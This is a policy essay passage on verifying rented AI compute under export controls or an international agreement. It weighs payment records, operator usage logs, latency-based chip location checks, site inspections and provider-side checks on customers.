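Training produces a model file that its owner can copy. A model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek v3, takes up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. The renter could download it in about nine minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Officials could then fine the operator or deny it more chips, which may discourage the next rental, but they could not recover every copy of the model.

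Acting quickly matters less when a company rents a cluster continuously to serve chatbot users or train one model after another. Cutting it off in the third month would still deprive it of the remaining years of its contract. Monthly payments are also most useful as evidence here, because a long series reveals more than a single invoice.

### Evidence from outside the payment system

Investigators of the hosting companies started mainly from evidence other than payments. Researchers found Funnull by following its web addresses, and Zservers attracted attention through its advertising. Once officials knew which companies they were looking for, crypto addresses helped them identify the companies' money.

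The operator's usage logs are the best single source of evidence about how rented compute is used. They record which account used which machines, when, and how much data the machines exchanged, so investigators can use them to tell a large training job from a thousand small websites. But the operator has a motive to hide a customer that would require a licence, and foreign officials may need the local government's help to obtain the logs.

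Location checks can show that a chip has been moved, but not who is renting it. In one design, a chip signs a message from a server at a known place and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Such a check could show that a chip sold for use in Malaysia was in Shanghai. INF Tech's rented GPUs would have passed because they were in Jakarta, where Indosat said they were.

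Inspectors can count machines and compare the serial numbers with sales records. At Megaspeed's site, they reportedly found servers still in their crates, which no payment record would have shown. But inspectors need the host government's consent, they see the building only during the visit, and the renter may be thousands of kilometres away.

Inspectors can use payments to help check what an operator tells them. Suppose the operator says it rents 200 B200s to a Chinese customer, well below the 334 that would exceed the November threshold. At $4 per GPU-hour, the rent should be about $580,000 a month. If the customer pays $1.5 million, that would cover about 510 B200s, and the operator would have to explain the difference. It might have a good explanation, such as storage, technical support or a deposit, but inspectors would know which logs to ask for.

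### Rented compute under an international agreement

US controls restrict compute mainly by where the customer's parent company is headquartered. An international limit on AI training would more naturally depend on the amount of compute, regardless of the customer. It would count a Chinese company's rental in Oregon, which the November rule probably does not restrict, the same way as a Chinese company's rental in Malaysia or an American company's rental.

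Published proposals, such as Egan and Heim's scheme and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, place the checks mostly on providers and chips. Under either proposal, a developer could not avoid the limit just by renting compute, because the provider would have to verify the customer before supplying a large amount.

Banks would be poorly placed to enforce such a limit, because a company that trains a model on its own machines makes no rental payment for a bank to block, and the largest AI developers own many of their machines. Governments would also be reluctant to open their banks' records to a rival, because those records cover much more than compute. They may be more willing to share chip counts and usage reports, which are narrower.

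Payments could still help find a data centre that a country had failed to declare. Its owner would have to buy servers, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity, probably from several suppliers. A government that noticed these purchases could ask for an inspection if the agreement gave it the right to one.
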